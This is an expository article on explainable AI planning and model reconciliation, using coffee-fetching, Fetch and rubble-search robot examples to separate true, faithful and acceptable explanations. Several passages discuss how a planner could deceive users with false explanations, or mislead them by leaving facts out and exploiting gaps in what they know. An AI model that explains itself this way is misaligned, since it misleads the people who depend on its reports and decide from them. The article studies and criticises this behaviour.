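# True and acceptable explanations in human-aware AI planning, and when leaving something out misleads

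## Plans, mental models and what counts as an explanation

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing sequences of actions. A program called a planner takes a description of a situation, a goal and the available actions, and searches for a sequence that leads from the situation to the goal. Researchers have applied planners to drilling, electricity networks and robots that search damaged buildings. Human-aware planning also takes into account the people who watch the system or work beside it. They have their own ideas of what it can and should do, so even a good plan may seem odd to them.

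Explainable planning, a field that took shape around 2017, deals with what to tell people when a system's plan seems wrong to them. The obvious test of an explanation is whether the person finds the plan right after hearing it. A statement can pass that test even if it is false, incomplete, or has little to do with how the system reached its plan. How often this happens, and how much it harms the listener, depends on the system.

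### A planning model

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the example of a software agent whose goal is to get coffee. The kitchen has free, low-quality coffee but requires a staff card, a colleague's office has better coffee, and a shop sells good coffee. To illustrate the parts of a planning problem, we can adapt this example by leaving out the colleague, making the agent a robot and inventing some costs.

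| Action | Conditions | Effects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take card | at desk, card on desk | has card | 1 |
| Go to kitchen | at desk, kitchen unlocked | at kitchen, no longer at desk | 2 |
| Draw coffee | at kitchen, has card, machine works | has coffee | 1 |
| Go to shop | at desk | at shop, no longer at desk | 6 |
| Pay | at shop, has money | has paid, no longer has money | 3 |
| Collect coffee | at shop, has paid | has coffee | 1 |

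A state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment. The robot starts at the desk, with a card in reach, money, an unlocked kitchen and a working machine. It can do an action only when all the action's conditions hold. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book-length account of this research, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) write the result of doing action *a* in state *s* as (*s* \ dels(*a*)) ∪ adds(*a*), which removes the facts that the action deletes and then puts in the ones it adds. A planning model is the tuple ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩, which lists the possible facts, the actions, the initial state, the goal and the cost of each action. A plan is valid if it reaches the goal from the initial state. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a valid plan is best, or optimal, if no other valid plan costs less.

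The kitchen plan (take card, go to kitchen, draw coffee) costs 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The shop plan costs 6 + 3 + 1 = 10, so the robot should go to the kitchen.

The theory requires the *best* plan partly for convenience. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans, and no algorithm can find the optimal plan in every case for hybrid systems, which mix discrete steps with continuously changing quantities. Still, the requirement makes disagreements easy to state.

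### One plan in two models

Suppose the kitchen machine is broken, and the robot's planning model includes this fact but the person at the desk doesn't know it. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati distinguish two planning models for cases like this. The system plans with the agent's model, while the mental model is the one the person attributes to the agent and uses to judge its plans. An invalid plan gets infinite cost, so a table with four cells can show the disagreement.

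| Plan | Cost in the agent's model | Cost in the mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | ∞ | 4 |
| Shop | 10 | 10 |

The robot sets off for the shop, which is the best it can do. The person thinks it is using 10 units where 4 would have been enough, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

The robot's model and the observer's can also differ about the robot's body. Sreedharan and colleagues show a robot on a grid avoiding the straight route to its goal because its arm sticks out and might hit the wall. An observer whose mental model lacks the arm sees a pointless detour.

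A system has no direct access to a person's mental model, so it works with an estimate. Early research assumed that the estimate was right. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) rejects this assumption as unrealistic for assistive robots, because people would have to spell out everything they think about the robot. Its method uses a language model to predict, from the person's question, how their mental model differs from the robot's. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that if the estimate is wrong, the robot can infer this when its explanation fails to satisfy the person, and then ask for more information. But an explanation that satisfies the person for the wrong reason gives the system no sign that its estimate needs correcting.

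### Why this plan and not that one?

When the person at the desk asks, "Why are you going to the shop?", they almost certainly mean "instead of the kitchen". The alternative that the person expected or asks about is called the foil. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review that draws on the philosophy and psychology of explanation, argues that people explain an event relative to some other event that did not happen, even when nobody mentions it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. Miller also cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some questions have no foil because people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity. But they too connect questions that have a foil with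 surprise, which prompts most questions about plans.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) provides some direct evidence for planning. The study showed 15 people videos of plans from three domains and collected their questions. Of the 168 questions, 157 were "why" questions, and about 90% of all the questions both implied a foil and concerned a particular choice in the plan. The most common type, with 75 questions, asked why the plan used an action at all. The sample is small, and the significance test treats each person's questions as independent, but the margin is wide enough that this hardly matters. A more serious limit is that the hypothesis concerned people who already know the planning model well. Krarup and colleagues note that users of an automated drilling system first asked about the model as a whole and turned to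 single actions once they trusted it.

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, dismiss "because it got me closer to the goal" as a statement of the obvious. The person asking wants knowledge that they think the system has and they lack. A proper answer shows that the foil fails or is no better than the actual plan. The two must be compared by the same measure, since one plan can be cheaper but slower than another. For the coffee robot, "The kitchen machine is broken" is a proper answer.

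The foil also determines how much the explanation includes. In one of Winikoff's examples, the agent fetches its own staff card. The full answer to "why did you do that?" has six parts, including that the colleague is out of her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the person asks why the agent took its own card instead of someone else's, the answer can leave out four of those parts, which are true but not needed, and say only that the agent had a card and prefers using its own to borrowing one.

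A contrastive explanation only works if the system has the right foil, meaning the alternative the person has in mind. Winikoff tested such explanations on people. In one scenario, a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the short explanation contrasted this with tossing the pancake in the air. Respondents tended to prefer the full explanation. Winikoff guesses, plausibly, that they weren't thinking of tossing as the alternative, and that the contrast with it had filtered out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip.

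### Explaining the algorithm, the model or the plan

*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020), a survey of the field, sorts explanations by what they are about. An explanation about the algorithm shows the steps of the search, for instance as an interactive picture of the options the planner went through, and mostly helps programmers debug the planner. An explanation about the model points to the facts, conditions and costs that make the plan a good one. An explanation about the plan describes or summarizes it, as when a robot puts its route into words at a chosen level of detail.

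Most of the research concerns the model. End users typically care more about the task than about the search, and people can check whether a plan is best without knowing how the planner found it. But an explanation about the model shows that the plan is good and may have little to do with how the planner arrived at it. Miller uses "justification" for an account of why a decision is good that need not describe how the decision was actually made. Krarup and colleagues accept the same limit for their own method, which cannot directly address questions about the planning process because it is designed to work with any planner.

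According to the survey, people need explanations about the model for two reasons, which often occur together. One is that they cannot compute as much as a planner can. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon so that the network can meet the evening peak within its thermal limits. It acts early because the load is too heavy by evening to reconfigure anything. An engineer might know every relevant fact and still not see how the afternoon change relates to the evening peak. An explanation that traced the steps between them would help.

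The other reason is that the person's model differs from the planner's. Help with the arithmetic is no use here, because the person at the desk has added up the costs correctly and needs a new fact. Model reconciliation, the approach of *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), supplies such facts until the plan is also best in the person's mental model. It sets the first problem aside by assuming that the person can plan as well as the planner.

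### Contrastive, selective, social

The survey also adopts three properties of human explanation from Miller's review. Explanations are contrastive, in the sense above. They are selective, because people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and instead pick one or two causes from a great many, with some bias. They are also social, because explainers fit them to what they think the listener already believes.

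Truth is not on the list, though Miller calls it necessary but not sufficient. For example, oxygen was certainly in the atmosphere when the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, but "faulty seals", which Miller treats as likely rather than known, is a better explanation because everybody takes the oxygen for granted. The claim that truth is necessary is weaker than it looks, because a footnote defines the relevant facts as those that are true or that the listener considers likely. Elsewhere Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may serve better than the true cause if the aim is to win someone's trust.

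Suppose the kitchen machine works and the robot is going to the shop for some other reason, yet it replies, "The kitchen machine is broken." This reply is false, but it has all three properties: it addresses the foil, gives a single cause and fits what the person already believes about coffee machines.

### True, faithful, acceptable, permissible

An explanation can be judged by four separate criteria. It is *true* if every statement in it holds in the agent's model, and *faithful* if it names what the agent used to reach its decision. It is *acceptable* if the person no longer objects to the plan after hearing it, and *permissible* if it was morally all right to say this much and withhold the rest.

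Sreedharan and colleagues call faithfulness "soundness", meaning a guarantee that the explanation is really the reason behind the decision. Their term "satisfactoriness" is close to acceptability, and they warn that a misleading explanation may satisfy users if it matches what they want to hear. Acceptability also determines when the conversation ends. In the explanation process that Chakraborti and colleagues describe in the survey, questions and answers continue until the person is satisfied. The dialogue that Krarup and colleagues built stops at the same point, and they note that a user might leave it convinced that his or her own plan was better all along.

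The errand shows how these answers can differ. This time the machine is broken and the kitchen is also locked, because managers are in there discussing redundancies. The planner rejects the kitchen plan because the door is locked, and never checks whether the machine works. When the person asks why the robot is going to the shop, it replies that the kitchen machine is broken. This is true and satisfies the person, but it is not faithful, since the state of the machine played no part in the search. Whether it is permissible depends on facts outside the planning model. It is probably fine if the meeting is confidential and the person only wanted coffee, but harder to defend if their lunch is in the kitchen fridge and they now set off to get it.

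Sreedharan and colleagues offer a test that bears on faithfulness. If a system refuses a loan for lack of collateral and the applicant then produces collateral, the refusal should go away. The robot's answer fails this test, because the robot would still go to the shop if the machine were repaired. But an answer that named the locked door would also fail, because the broken machine would still rule out the kitchen. When either obstacle is enough by itself, removing them one at a time doesn't show which one the planner acted on, so someone has to examine what the planner actually did.

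True explanations can also fail to convince. Winikoff compared people who received full explanations, which software generated from the agent's own goal structure, with people who received none. The analysis covered 104 respondents, including a third group that received contrastive explanations. In two of six scenarios, people who received the full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing. Winikoff speculates that the explanations were too long or too complex, but the experiment did not test this. Shortening them risks leaving out information people want. Miller reports an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues on song recommendations in which people liked correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification when they got them.

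In this definition, "true" means true in the agent's model, which may be wrong. As Chakraborti and colleagues note in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, a robot can explain only with respect to what it takes to be the case. Suppose someone repaired the coffee machine this morning, but the robot's information dates from last night. If the robot says the machine is broken, a person who correctly believed it was working is now wrong. The robot has misled them without lying, since its statement agreed with all the information it had.

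The user can also correct the agent's model, as in the version of model reconciliation described in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025), where the agent may have incomplete or false information. For that to work here, the person has to tell the robot that they had a cup from the kitchen ten minutes ago, and not assume that it knows better.

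## The crouching robot, explained only with true statements

The Fetch is a robot with an arm on a mobile base. Before it drives, it has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso, or it may topple over. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, the robot has to carry a block from one place to another. It plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down. Its user sees no point in tucking the arm and expects only the other three steps.

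| Action | Agent's model | Mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | needs a tucked arm and a lowered torso | needs neither |
| Tuck | tucks the arm and lowers the torso | tucks the arm |
| Crouch | lowers the torso | lowers the torso |

Tucking also lowers the torso because the arm has to rest on the base. So the user doesn't know three facts: driving needs a tucked arm, driving needs a lowered torso, and tucking lowers the torso. The example doesn't specify action costs, but if every action costs 1, the robot's plan costs 4 and the user's plan costs 3.

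### Turning a model into statements

To work out what to tell the user, the robot has to compare the two models piece by piece. Both are written in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a standard format for planning tasks. The method breaks each model into short statements of six kinds. Each statement specifies a fact in the initial state, a fact in the goal, a condition of an action, a fact the action adds, a fact it deletes, or its cost. For example, the agent's model contains the statement "tuck-has-add-effect-crouched", but the mental model doesn't.

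Γ(M) is the set of statements that make up a model M. The agent's model is Mᴿ, and the mental model is Mᴴ. Their differences are Γ(Mᴿ) Δ Γ(Mᴴ), the statements that appear in one set but not the other. A model update adds one statement to the mental model or removes one. An explanation is a set of updates, and its length is the number of updates in it. Three differences allow 2³ = 8 possible sets of updates, and ten allow 1,024.

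A model reconciliation problem is a tuple ⟨π, ⟨Mᴿ, Mᴴ⟩⟩, where Mᴿ is the agent's model, Mᴴ is the human's mental model, and π is a plan that is optimal in Mᴿ. If C(π, M) is the cost of π in a model M, and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M, then C(π, Mᴿ) = C*(Mᴿ). A complete explanation changes Mᴴ into an updated mental model M′ in which π is also optimal, so that C(π, M′) = C*(M′).

The 2017 definition also accepted explanations that only brought the plan closer to being optimal. In *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a longer account of the same method, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) require the plan to become optimal. They add a version for a user who names a foil, in which the plan must work in M′ and cost strictly less than the foil.

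### Which true statements are enough?

The robot can combine its three updates in eight ways. With every action costing 1, the results are as follows.

| What the user learns | Cost of the robot's plan | Cost of the cheapest plan | Is the robot's plan best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | no |
| Driving needs a tucked arm | 4 | 4 | yes |
| Driving needs a lowered torso | ∞ | 4 | no |
| Tucking lowers the torso | 4 | 3 | no |
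| Driving needs a tucked arm and a lowered torso | ∞ | 5 | no |
| Driving needs a tucked arm; tucking lowers the torso | 4 | 4 | yes |
| Driving needs a lowered torso; tucking lowers the torso | 4 | 4 | yes |
| All three facts | 4 | 4 | yes |

The minimal explanation is that driving needs a tucked arm, the only update that works by itself. It stops working if the user later learns that driving also needs a lowered torso. They still don't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so they would expect the robot to tuck and then crouch.

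A monotonic explanation remains valid whatever true statements are added to it. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* gives one in which driving needs a lowered torso and tucking the arm lowers it. (The printed version attaches the condition to the return journey, presumably by mistake.) This explanation doesn't contain the minimal one, but the table has another monotonic explanation of the same length that does, in which driving needs a tucked arm and tucking lowers the torso. A robot that chose this one could give the minimal explanation first and add the rest later without switching to a different explanation.

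The published monotonic explanation only just passes the general test, which allows ties. It doesn't mention that driving needs a tucked arm, so the user would think the robot could crouch and drive with its arm out for the same cost of 4. If the user asked "Why not just crouch?", the explanation would fail the stricter test for a named foil. Sreedharan and colleagues treat the general test as covering every particular foil, but it doesn't when two plans tie.

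Two other kinds of explanation require no search. A "model patch" tells the user every difference between the models. This always works and nothing can overturn it, but it may be very long. A "plan patch" covers only the actions in the plan. For the Fetch, the two patches contain the same three statements, because the models differ only about driving and tucking. In general, a plan patch can include things the user doesn't need and still leave out the reason for the plan. The coffee robot, for instance, goes to the shop because the kitchen machine is broken. No action in the shop plan involves that machine, so the plan patch would be empty.

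### Searching from opposite ends

The search for a minimal explanation starts from the mental model, before the robot has told the user anything. It proceeds as follows:

1. Take the shortest set of updates that the search has not yet examined, and apply it to the mental model.
2. Find the cheapest plan in the resulting model.
3. If the robot's plan costs no more than that, stop and return the set.
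4. Otherwise, extend the set by one update in every allowed way, add the new sets to the queue and go back to step 1.

The search tries every set of one update before any set of two, so when it finds a set that works, no working set is smaller. Among sets of the same size, it starts with updates about actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the person would currently prefer. For the Fetch, it finds that the empty set fails, tries single updates and stops at the one about the tucked arm.

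The search for a monotonic explanation starts from the agent's model, as if the robot had already told the user everything, and removes statements. It looks for the largest set of statements that the robot can safely withhold, and the robot then tells the user the rest. If withholding a set would stop the plan from being best, the search discards every larger set that contains it. The Fetch can leave out that driving needs a tucked arm, or that driving needs a lowered torso, but not both. It can never leave out that tucking lowers the torso, so it always has to tell the user two things.

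### Where truth comes in

Both searches may add a statement to the mental model only if the agent's model contains it, and remove a statement only if the agent's model lacks it. Every update therefore brings the mental model closer to the agent's model, and every explanation is true.

But this restriction only limits which updates the search can try. The test of success, C(π, M′) = C*(M′), doesn't include it, so a false statement can pass too. Suppose the Fetch told its user that it had to tuck its arm before it could put the block down. The robot's model contains no such condition, but its plan would now be optimal in the user's model. The search doesn't return this explanation because the restriction keeps it from being considered. The 2017 paper ends by noting that a planner without the restriction could deceive people with explanations it knows to be untrue.

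In this setting, the robot loses little by telling only the truth. Its plan is optimal in its own model, so it can always explain the plan by telling the user every difference between that model and the user's. A true explanation may, however, be longer than a false one.

The restriction applies to what the robot tells the user, not to everything the user ends up believing. After the minimal explanation, the user still doesn't know that the torso has to be down. Sreedharan and colleagues compare this kind of omission to schools teaching Newtonian physics before relativity, and to doctors giving patients less detail than they give colleagues. The comparison with doctors fits better, because relativity corrects Newtonian physics as well as adding to it, whereas a minimal explanation contains nothing the robot would later have to take back.

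### Length and computing time

The searches can take a long time because they have to solve a planning task for every model they test. The researchers measured the time on four problems from each of three standard domains: stacking blocks (BlocksWorld), delivering packages (Logistics) and operating a planetary rover (Rover). No people took part. The researchers made each mental model by randomly deleting conditions and effects from the agent's model.

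| | BlocksWorld | Rover | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| All differences | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Updates in a plan patch | 4–8 | 9–10 | 5 |
| Updates in a monotonic explanation | 3–5 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Updates in a minimal explanation | 2–3 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Seconds to find a monotonic explanation | 305–1,101 | 2,018–3,801 | 9–14 |
| Seconds to find a minimal explanation | 12–127 | 13–105 | 71–100 |

In BlocksWorld and Rover, the robot could justify its plan with three or fewer of the ten differences, but in Logistics it needed nearly all of them.

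*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* gives the rule of thumb that minimal explanations are shorter than monotonic ones. Its results support this only in BlocksWorld. In the other eight problems the two had the same length, so a robot could have given the more durable monotonic explanation without taking more of the person's time. Computing the monotonic explanation took 20 to 300 times as long in Rover. It was faster in Logistics, because withholding a single statement was usually enough to spoil the plan and the search soon had nothing left to try.

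Computing time also rises steeply with the number of differences. In a separate BlocksWorld test, the search for a minimal explanation of one plan took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

To save time, the researchers also tried an approximate search. It checks that the robot's plan works in the updated mental model, that either this plan's cost has fallen or the person's expected plan no longer works, and that each action supplies something that a later action or the goal needs. It doesn't look for the lowest-cost plan. This saved almost no time in BlocksWorld and Rover. In two Logistics problems it cut the time from about 100 seconds to 36, but only by stopping too early. It returned three updates, which can't have made the plan optimal because the shortest complete explanation had five.

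The simulated users were also unusually easy to correct, because they lacked some conditions and effects but never believed in ones that didn't exist. The robot therefore only had to add statements. Real people make both kinds of mistake, and probably not at random.

### When the robot has to guess what the user believes

So far the robot has known exactly what its user believes. Sreedharan and colleagues admit that there is "no PDDL inside the human's head", and extend the method to cases where the robot is unsure whether some statements belong in the user's mental model. If it is unsure about *k* statements, there are 2*ᵏ* possible mental models, and the robot looks for a single explanation that works in all of them.

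Testing every possible model would be slow, so the method builds two extreme ones. The most permissive model makes planning as easy as possible by including all the uncertain initial facts and helpful effects, but none of the uncertain conditions, deletions or goals. The strictest model is the reverse. If the robot's plan works in the strictest model, it works in all of them, and if no plan is better in the most permissive model, no plan is better in any of them. With 16 possible models, this took 292 seconds instead of 936, but with only two it saved no time.

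An explanation that covers every possibility may tell people things they already know. In 26 of the 30 test problems, the explanation included updates about statements the robot was unsure of. The robot can avoid some of this by asking. In one example, a robot in a damaged building asks its commander whether she knows that a path has collapsed. She does, so the plan already makes sense to her and the robot explains nothing further. Sreedharan and colleagues remark that a robot which uses gaps in a person's knowledge to keep its explanations short could be lying by omission.

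The researchers also made sure the simulated person's actual beliefs were always among the possibilities. The guarantee doesn't cover a user whose misconception is missing from the robot's set of possibilities.

### Perfect reasoners

The user must also believe each update and draw the right conclusions from it. Later experiments examined whether users believe the updates. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest relaxing the assumption that the user plans as well as the planner, by accepting any plan whose cost is within a margin δ of the lowest.

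A margin suits people who don't notice or don't mind a little waste. If the margin δ were greater than 1, the Fetch wouldn't need to explain its extra action. But a margin doesn't help someone like the electricity engineer, who may have all the facts and still not see why the plan is good.

### Does the plan have to be the best one?

Krarup and colleagues call it "troublesome" to assume that a plan must be optimal before a system can explain it. No algorithm can guarantee an optimal plan for the tasks they work on, which involve durations and numerical quantities, and the same is true for hybrid systems. The user and the system may also judge plans by different standards. Krarup and colleagues accept that one could include preferences in the two models and then reconcile the models, but say this had received little attention.

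Their own experiments show that practical planners often miss the best plan. They took plans from an existing planner, added randomly generated restrictions and had it plan again. Adding restrictions can't produce a plan better than an optimal one, but on the harder problems many of the new plans were better than the originals. One original plan lasted 256 time units, and forcing the planner to replace a single action led to a plan about 85 units shorter.

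Suppose a weaker planner had the Fetch pick up the block, tuck, crouch, drive and put the block down, at a cost of 5. The crouch is unnecessary because tucking already lowers the torso. If the robot tells its user that driving needs a tucked arm and a lowered torso, but leaves out that tucking does both, the lowest-cost plan the user can find also costs 5, as the table of eight combinations shows. The wasteful plan therefore looks optimal. Both statements are true, and the minimal search would return this pair because no shorter set works. The monotonic search would find no explanation, because the plan isn't optimal once the user knows everything. A minimal explanation is therefore much less trustworthy if the planner can't guarantee that its plan is optimal.

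Krarup and colleagues need neither an estimate of the user's mental model nor an optimal plan. Their system turns the user's question into a temporary restriction on the agent's own model, solves the restricted task and lets the user compare the new plan with the original. This suits a user who wants to explore alternatives, but it would do little for the Fetch's user. Krarup and colleagues assume that the user's understanding of what actions need and do matches the planner's model, and the Fetch's user gets this wrong. If the user asked for a plan without tucking, the planner would find none, because driving needs a tucked arm. Krarup and colleagues leave explaining such failures to future work.

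*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* also questions whether explanations need optimal plans. It applies model reconciliation to tasks that have no solution. The aim is for the user to see why the task is impossible, so the system doesn't have to find an optimal plan. In the paper's warehouse example, the user expects a robot to take a certain route. The system checks the route in the agent's model, finds an obstacle that the user doesn't know about and tells them. It can also reject a route that looks clear on the map because the robot's battery would run down too fast. The method assumes that the agent's model is complete, so an out-of-date map could lead the user to give up on a task that the robot could have done.

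## The pool robot that leaves a false belief in place

The Fetch's minimal explanation stops working if its user later learns that driving needs a lowered torso. In the workshop paper *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) tell a short story about a similar failure. A robot is inside a damaged building, and its supervisor, Dave, is outside with the original blueprint. Some walls have collapsed, and rubble lies across several routes.

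Dave asks a robot for a photo of the swimming pool. The robot sends him its plan, which goes through the pump and fan room. He asks why, since the blueprint shows direct paths from the engine room to the pool. The robot replies that there is rubble in two places, which it marks on the map, and that rubble hurts its feet. Dave accepts this. Later that day he notices that a wall beside the pool has collapsed, and says the robot could have come in that way. The robot answers that this area is blocked too.

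Everything the robot said was true, and its plan was the best available. The first explanation was also minimal, because once Dave knew about the two piles, no route on his map was better than the robot's. The robot didn't mention the fallen wall or the rubble near it, since neither mattered while Dave thought the wall was standing. When he saw the gap, he learned of a new route but had no reason to think there was rubble on it.

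The robot could have avoided the second objection without giving a longer explanation. Chakraborti and Kambhampati show a different pair of piles that also justifies the plan, even after Dave finds out about the gap. That pair is both a minimal and a monotonic explanation. Two piles can be enough for three routes if one pile lies on a stretch that two routes share.

The first explanation did no harm, because Dave asked about the gap before acting on what he had seen. He might not have asked if he had been in a hurry to send someone else into the building.

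### A map with numbers

The story doesn't give any costs, so here is an invented map with four routes to the pool. A route with rubble is still open, but climbing over the rubble is slow.

| Route | Cost the supervisor believes | True cost | What she doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| North corridor | 4 | 12 | rubble (north pile) |
| South corridor | 5 | 12 | rubble (south pile) |
| Gap in the east wall | no such route | 12 | the wall has collapsed; rubble behind it (east pile) |
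| Detour | 9 | 9 | nothing |

Without the east pile, the gap would be the best route, at a cost of 6. As things are, the robot takes the detour.

The two models differ in four facts: the three piles and the collapsed wall. Any explanation has to include the north and south piles, because otherwise the supervisor still thinks there is a route that costs 4 or 5. These two are enough, so they form the minimal explanation. If she then learns about the wall, this explanation fails, because the route through the gap seems to cost 6, unless she also knows about the east pile. The monotonic explanation therefore has three updates, one for each pile.

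Oddly, the monotonic explanation includes the rubble behind the wall but not the wall itself. The supervisor believes the wall is solid, so she may well wonder why the robot brings up the rubble. In a real conversation, the robot would probably have to tell her about the wall too, for a total of four updates.

Now suppose someone is hurt at the pool and the supervisor has to send a medic, whose costs are the same as the robot's.

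| What the supervisor knows | Route she picks | Cost she expects | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the blueprint | North corridor | 4 | 12 |
| North and south piles | Detour | 9 | 9 |
| North and south piles, and she has seen the gap | Gap | 6 | 12 |
| All three piles | Detour | 9 | 9 |
| All three piles, and she has seen the gap | Detour | 9 | 9 |

With the minimal explanation, she chooses correctly until she sees the gap. Then she sends the medic through it, and the journey costs 12 instead of 9. The robot told her nothing false, and she was right about the gap.

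This example extends the usual theory, in which the robot acts and the person only judges its plan. Here the supervisor also plans the medic's journey, using her own picture of the building rather than her model of the robot. Facts about rubble in her model of the robot also apply to her picture of the building, because rubble slows both the robot and the medic, but facts about the robot's arm would not.

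People act on such explanations. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues describe RADAR, an assistant that helps people make plans and uses minimal explanations. In one example, a commander fighting a fire asks why the suggested plan keeps alerting the fire chief. RADAR replies that alerting the chief is a condition for deploying both big engines and rescuers. The commander accepts the condition for rescuers but rejects it for engines, and RADAR corrects its own model and plans again. This veto protects the commander from false updates but not from the omission of true ones, because the commander can't approve or reject a fact that RADAR hasn't shown.

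### When does an omission mislead?

Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that people will base later decisions on a mental model that is only partly true, and they find it unclear what the agent should do about this. The medic's journey suggests a test that is not in their paper. An omission misleads when it leaves the person to choose a plan that is worse in reality than the one they would choose if they knew what was left out.

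Let *B* be what the person believes when they choose, and *B* + *O* the same beliefs after the robot has also told them the omitted facts *O*. Let π(*B*) be the plan they choose with beliefs *B*, and T(π) its true cost. Leaving out *O* misleads if

T(π(*B*)) > T(π(*B* + *O*)),

and the difference is what the omission costs. When the supervisor has seen the gap but hasn't heard about the east pile, the two sides are 12 and 9, so the omission costs 3. Before she saw the gap, both sides were 9 and the same omission cost nothing. The robot therefore can't settle the matter once, when it gives the explanation. If it finds out that she has seen the gap, it should tell her about the east pile then.

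The test can give different results for single facts and for combinations. Suppose the robot gives the minimal explanation and adds only that the east wall has collapsed. This true statement makes the supervisor's choice worse. She now chooses the gap, and the medic's journey costs 12, whereas she would have chosen the detour if the robot hadn't mentioned the wall. If the robot mentions both the wall and the east pile, she chooses the detour.

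A monotonic explanation can fail the test too. Suppose a second casualty is in a storeroom just inside the collapsed wall, in front of the east pile. A medic could get there through the gap at a cost of 3. But the supervisor has heard about the three piles and not about the wall, so she sends the medic round to the storeroom door at a cost of 8. The monotonic explanation only guarantees that the robot's plan will continue to look best. To rule out bad choices for every other goal, the robot might have to tell her every difference between the models.

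The robot can apply the test only with its own model. If someone has cleared the east pile since the robot last looked, and a supervisor has seen the gap, telling her about the pile raises the cost of her plan from 6 to 9.

Treating some facts as more important than others wouldn't fix the minimal search here. The search can give each update its own cost, as Sreedharan and colleagues note in their 2021 paper, but every explanation that works includes the north and south piles, so adding the east pile always raises the total, however low its cost. The search would also have to count the cost of leaving things out. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the supervisor will find the gap and send someone through it, at a cost of 3. The average cost of leaving out the east pile is then 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If the cost to her of listening to one more update is 0.5, the robot should mention the pile.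 If the chance is only one in ten, the average cost falls to 0.3 and the robot can leave it out.

### Explanations in instalments

New facts can also come from the robot itself. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a robot explain its plan bit by bit while carrying it out, so that the person has less to take in at once. But a later part of the explanation can make the person question something the robot has already done.

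The strictest method chooses each part of the explanation so that no further true fact about the robot's model can change how the plan so far looks. This is the monotonic requirement applied to the beginning of a plan. If all four routes on the invented map separate at the start, the robot would have to mention all three piles before it moved. A looser method makes only the next action look right. It relies on busy people not looking back at earlier steps, which would be risky with a supervisor who might reuse the route.

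Zakershahrak and colleagues tested their methods on people who supervised a simulated Mars rover and marked any actions they found questionable. The researchers had inserted two of the 30 actions at random. People who got a minimal explanation at the start marked 7.3 actions on average. The average was 8.8 when the same kind of explanation was split up at random, and between 4.9 and 5.3 for the three planned versions. Splitting up an explanation therefore seems to help only if each part comes at the right time.

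The study doesn't show whether the planned versions also made people too trusting, because the researchers excluded anyone who had accepted a random action. They recruited 150 people and analysed only the 94 who had spotted these actions. But they excluded a similar number from each group, between 10 and 12 of 30, so there is no sign that the planned versions made this mistake more common.

### Answering only the alternative the person names

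A system can shorten its explanation further by addressing only the foil, the alternative plan that the person names. Chakraborti and Kambhampati trace this version to *Hierarchical Expertise Level Modeling for User Specific Contrastive Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018), which is about finding minimal explanations for users whose model of the task is a simplified version of the planner's.

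Suppose the supervisor asks, "Why not the north corridor?" The robot tells her about the north pile of rubble. This raises the corridor's cost to 12 in her model, so the detour beats the foil and the explanation succeeds with a single update. But she still thinks the south corridor costs 5, because the robot left out the south pile. If she now sends a medic, she will choose that corridor, at a cost of 12 instead of 9. The omission misleads her at once, without any later discovery.

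She could ask about the south corridor next, and after two questions she would know as much as the minimal explanation would have told her. So an answer like this is safe only if she keeps asking. Someone who is curious about the robot's route may do so, but someone who already has an answer and needs to reach a casualty may not. The wording of the question also matters. Dave said there were direct "paths", in the plural, so telling him about rubble on one of them wouldn't have answered his question.

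RADAR-X, a later version of RADAR that Sreedharan and colleagues describe in their book, partly avoids this problem. The user can ask for a plan by listing some actions it should contain and constraints on their order. If such a plan exists, the system suggests one. If not, it first explains why the request is impossible. It can then do one of three things:

- suggest a plan that keeps as many of the requested actions as possible;
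- show all the largest sets of requested actions that can go together, and let the user pick one;
- show the smallest sets of requested actions that conflict, and ask the user which action to drop.

The explanation covers only the user's request, so it can leave the same kind of gap as the answer about the north corridor. But a user who accepts the plan RADAR-X suggests is following the system's model, so gaps in their own model do no harm. The robot could similarly say, "There's rubble in the north corridor, so use the detour." The supervisor would have to take this advice on trust, because the south corridor would still look better to her.

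### Asking what the person doesn't know

The robot can also shorten an explanation by asking the person questions. In *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) introduced explanations that include such questions and described the aim as reaching common ground with the person. But as Sreedharan and colleagues admit in the 2021 paper, the robot can also use the answers to exploit gaps in the person's knowledge.

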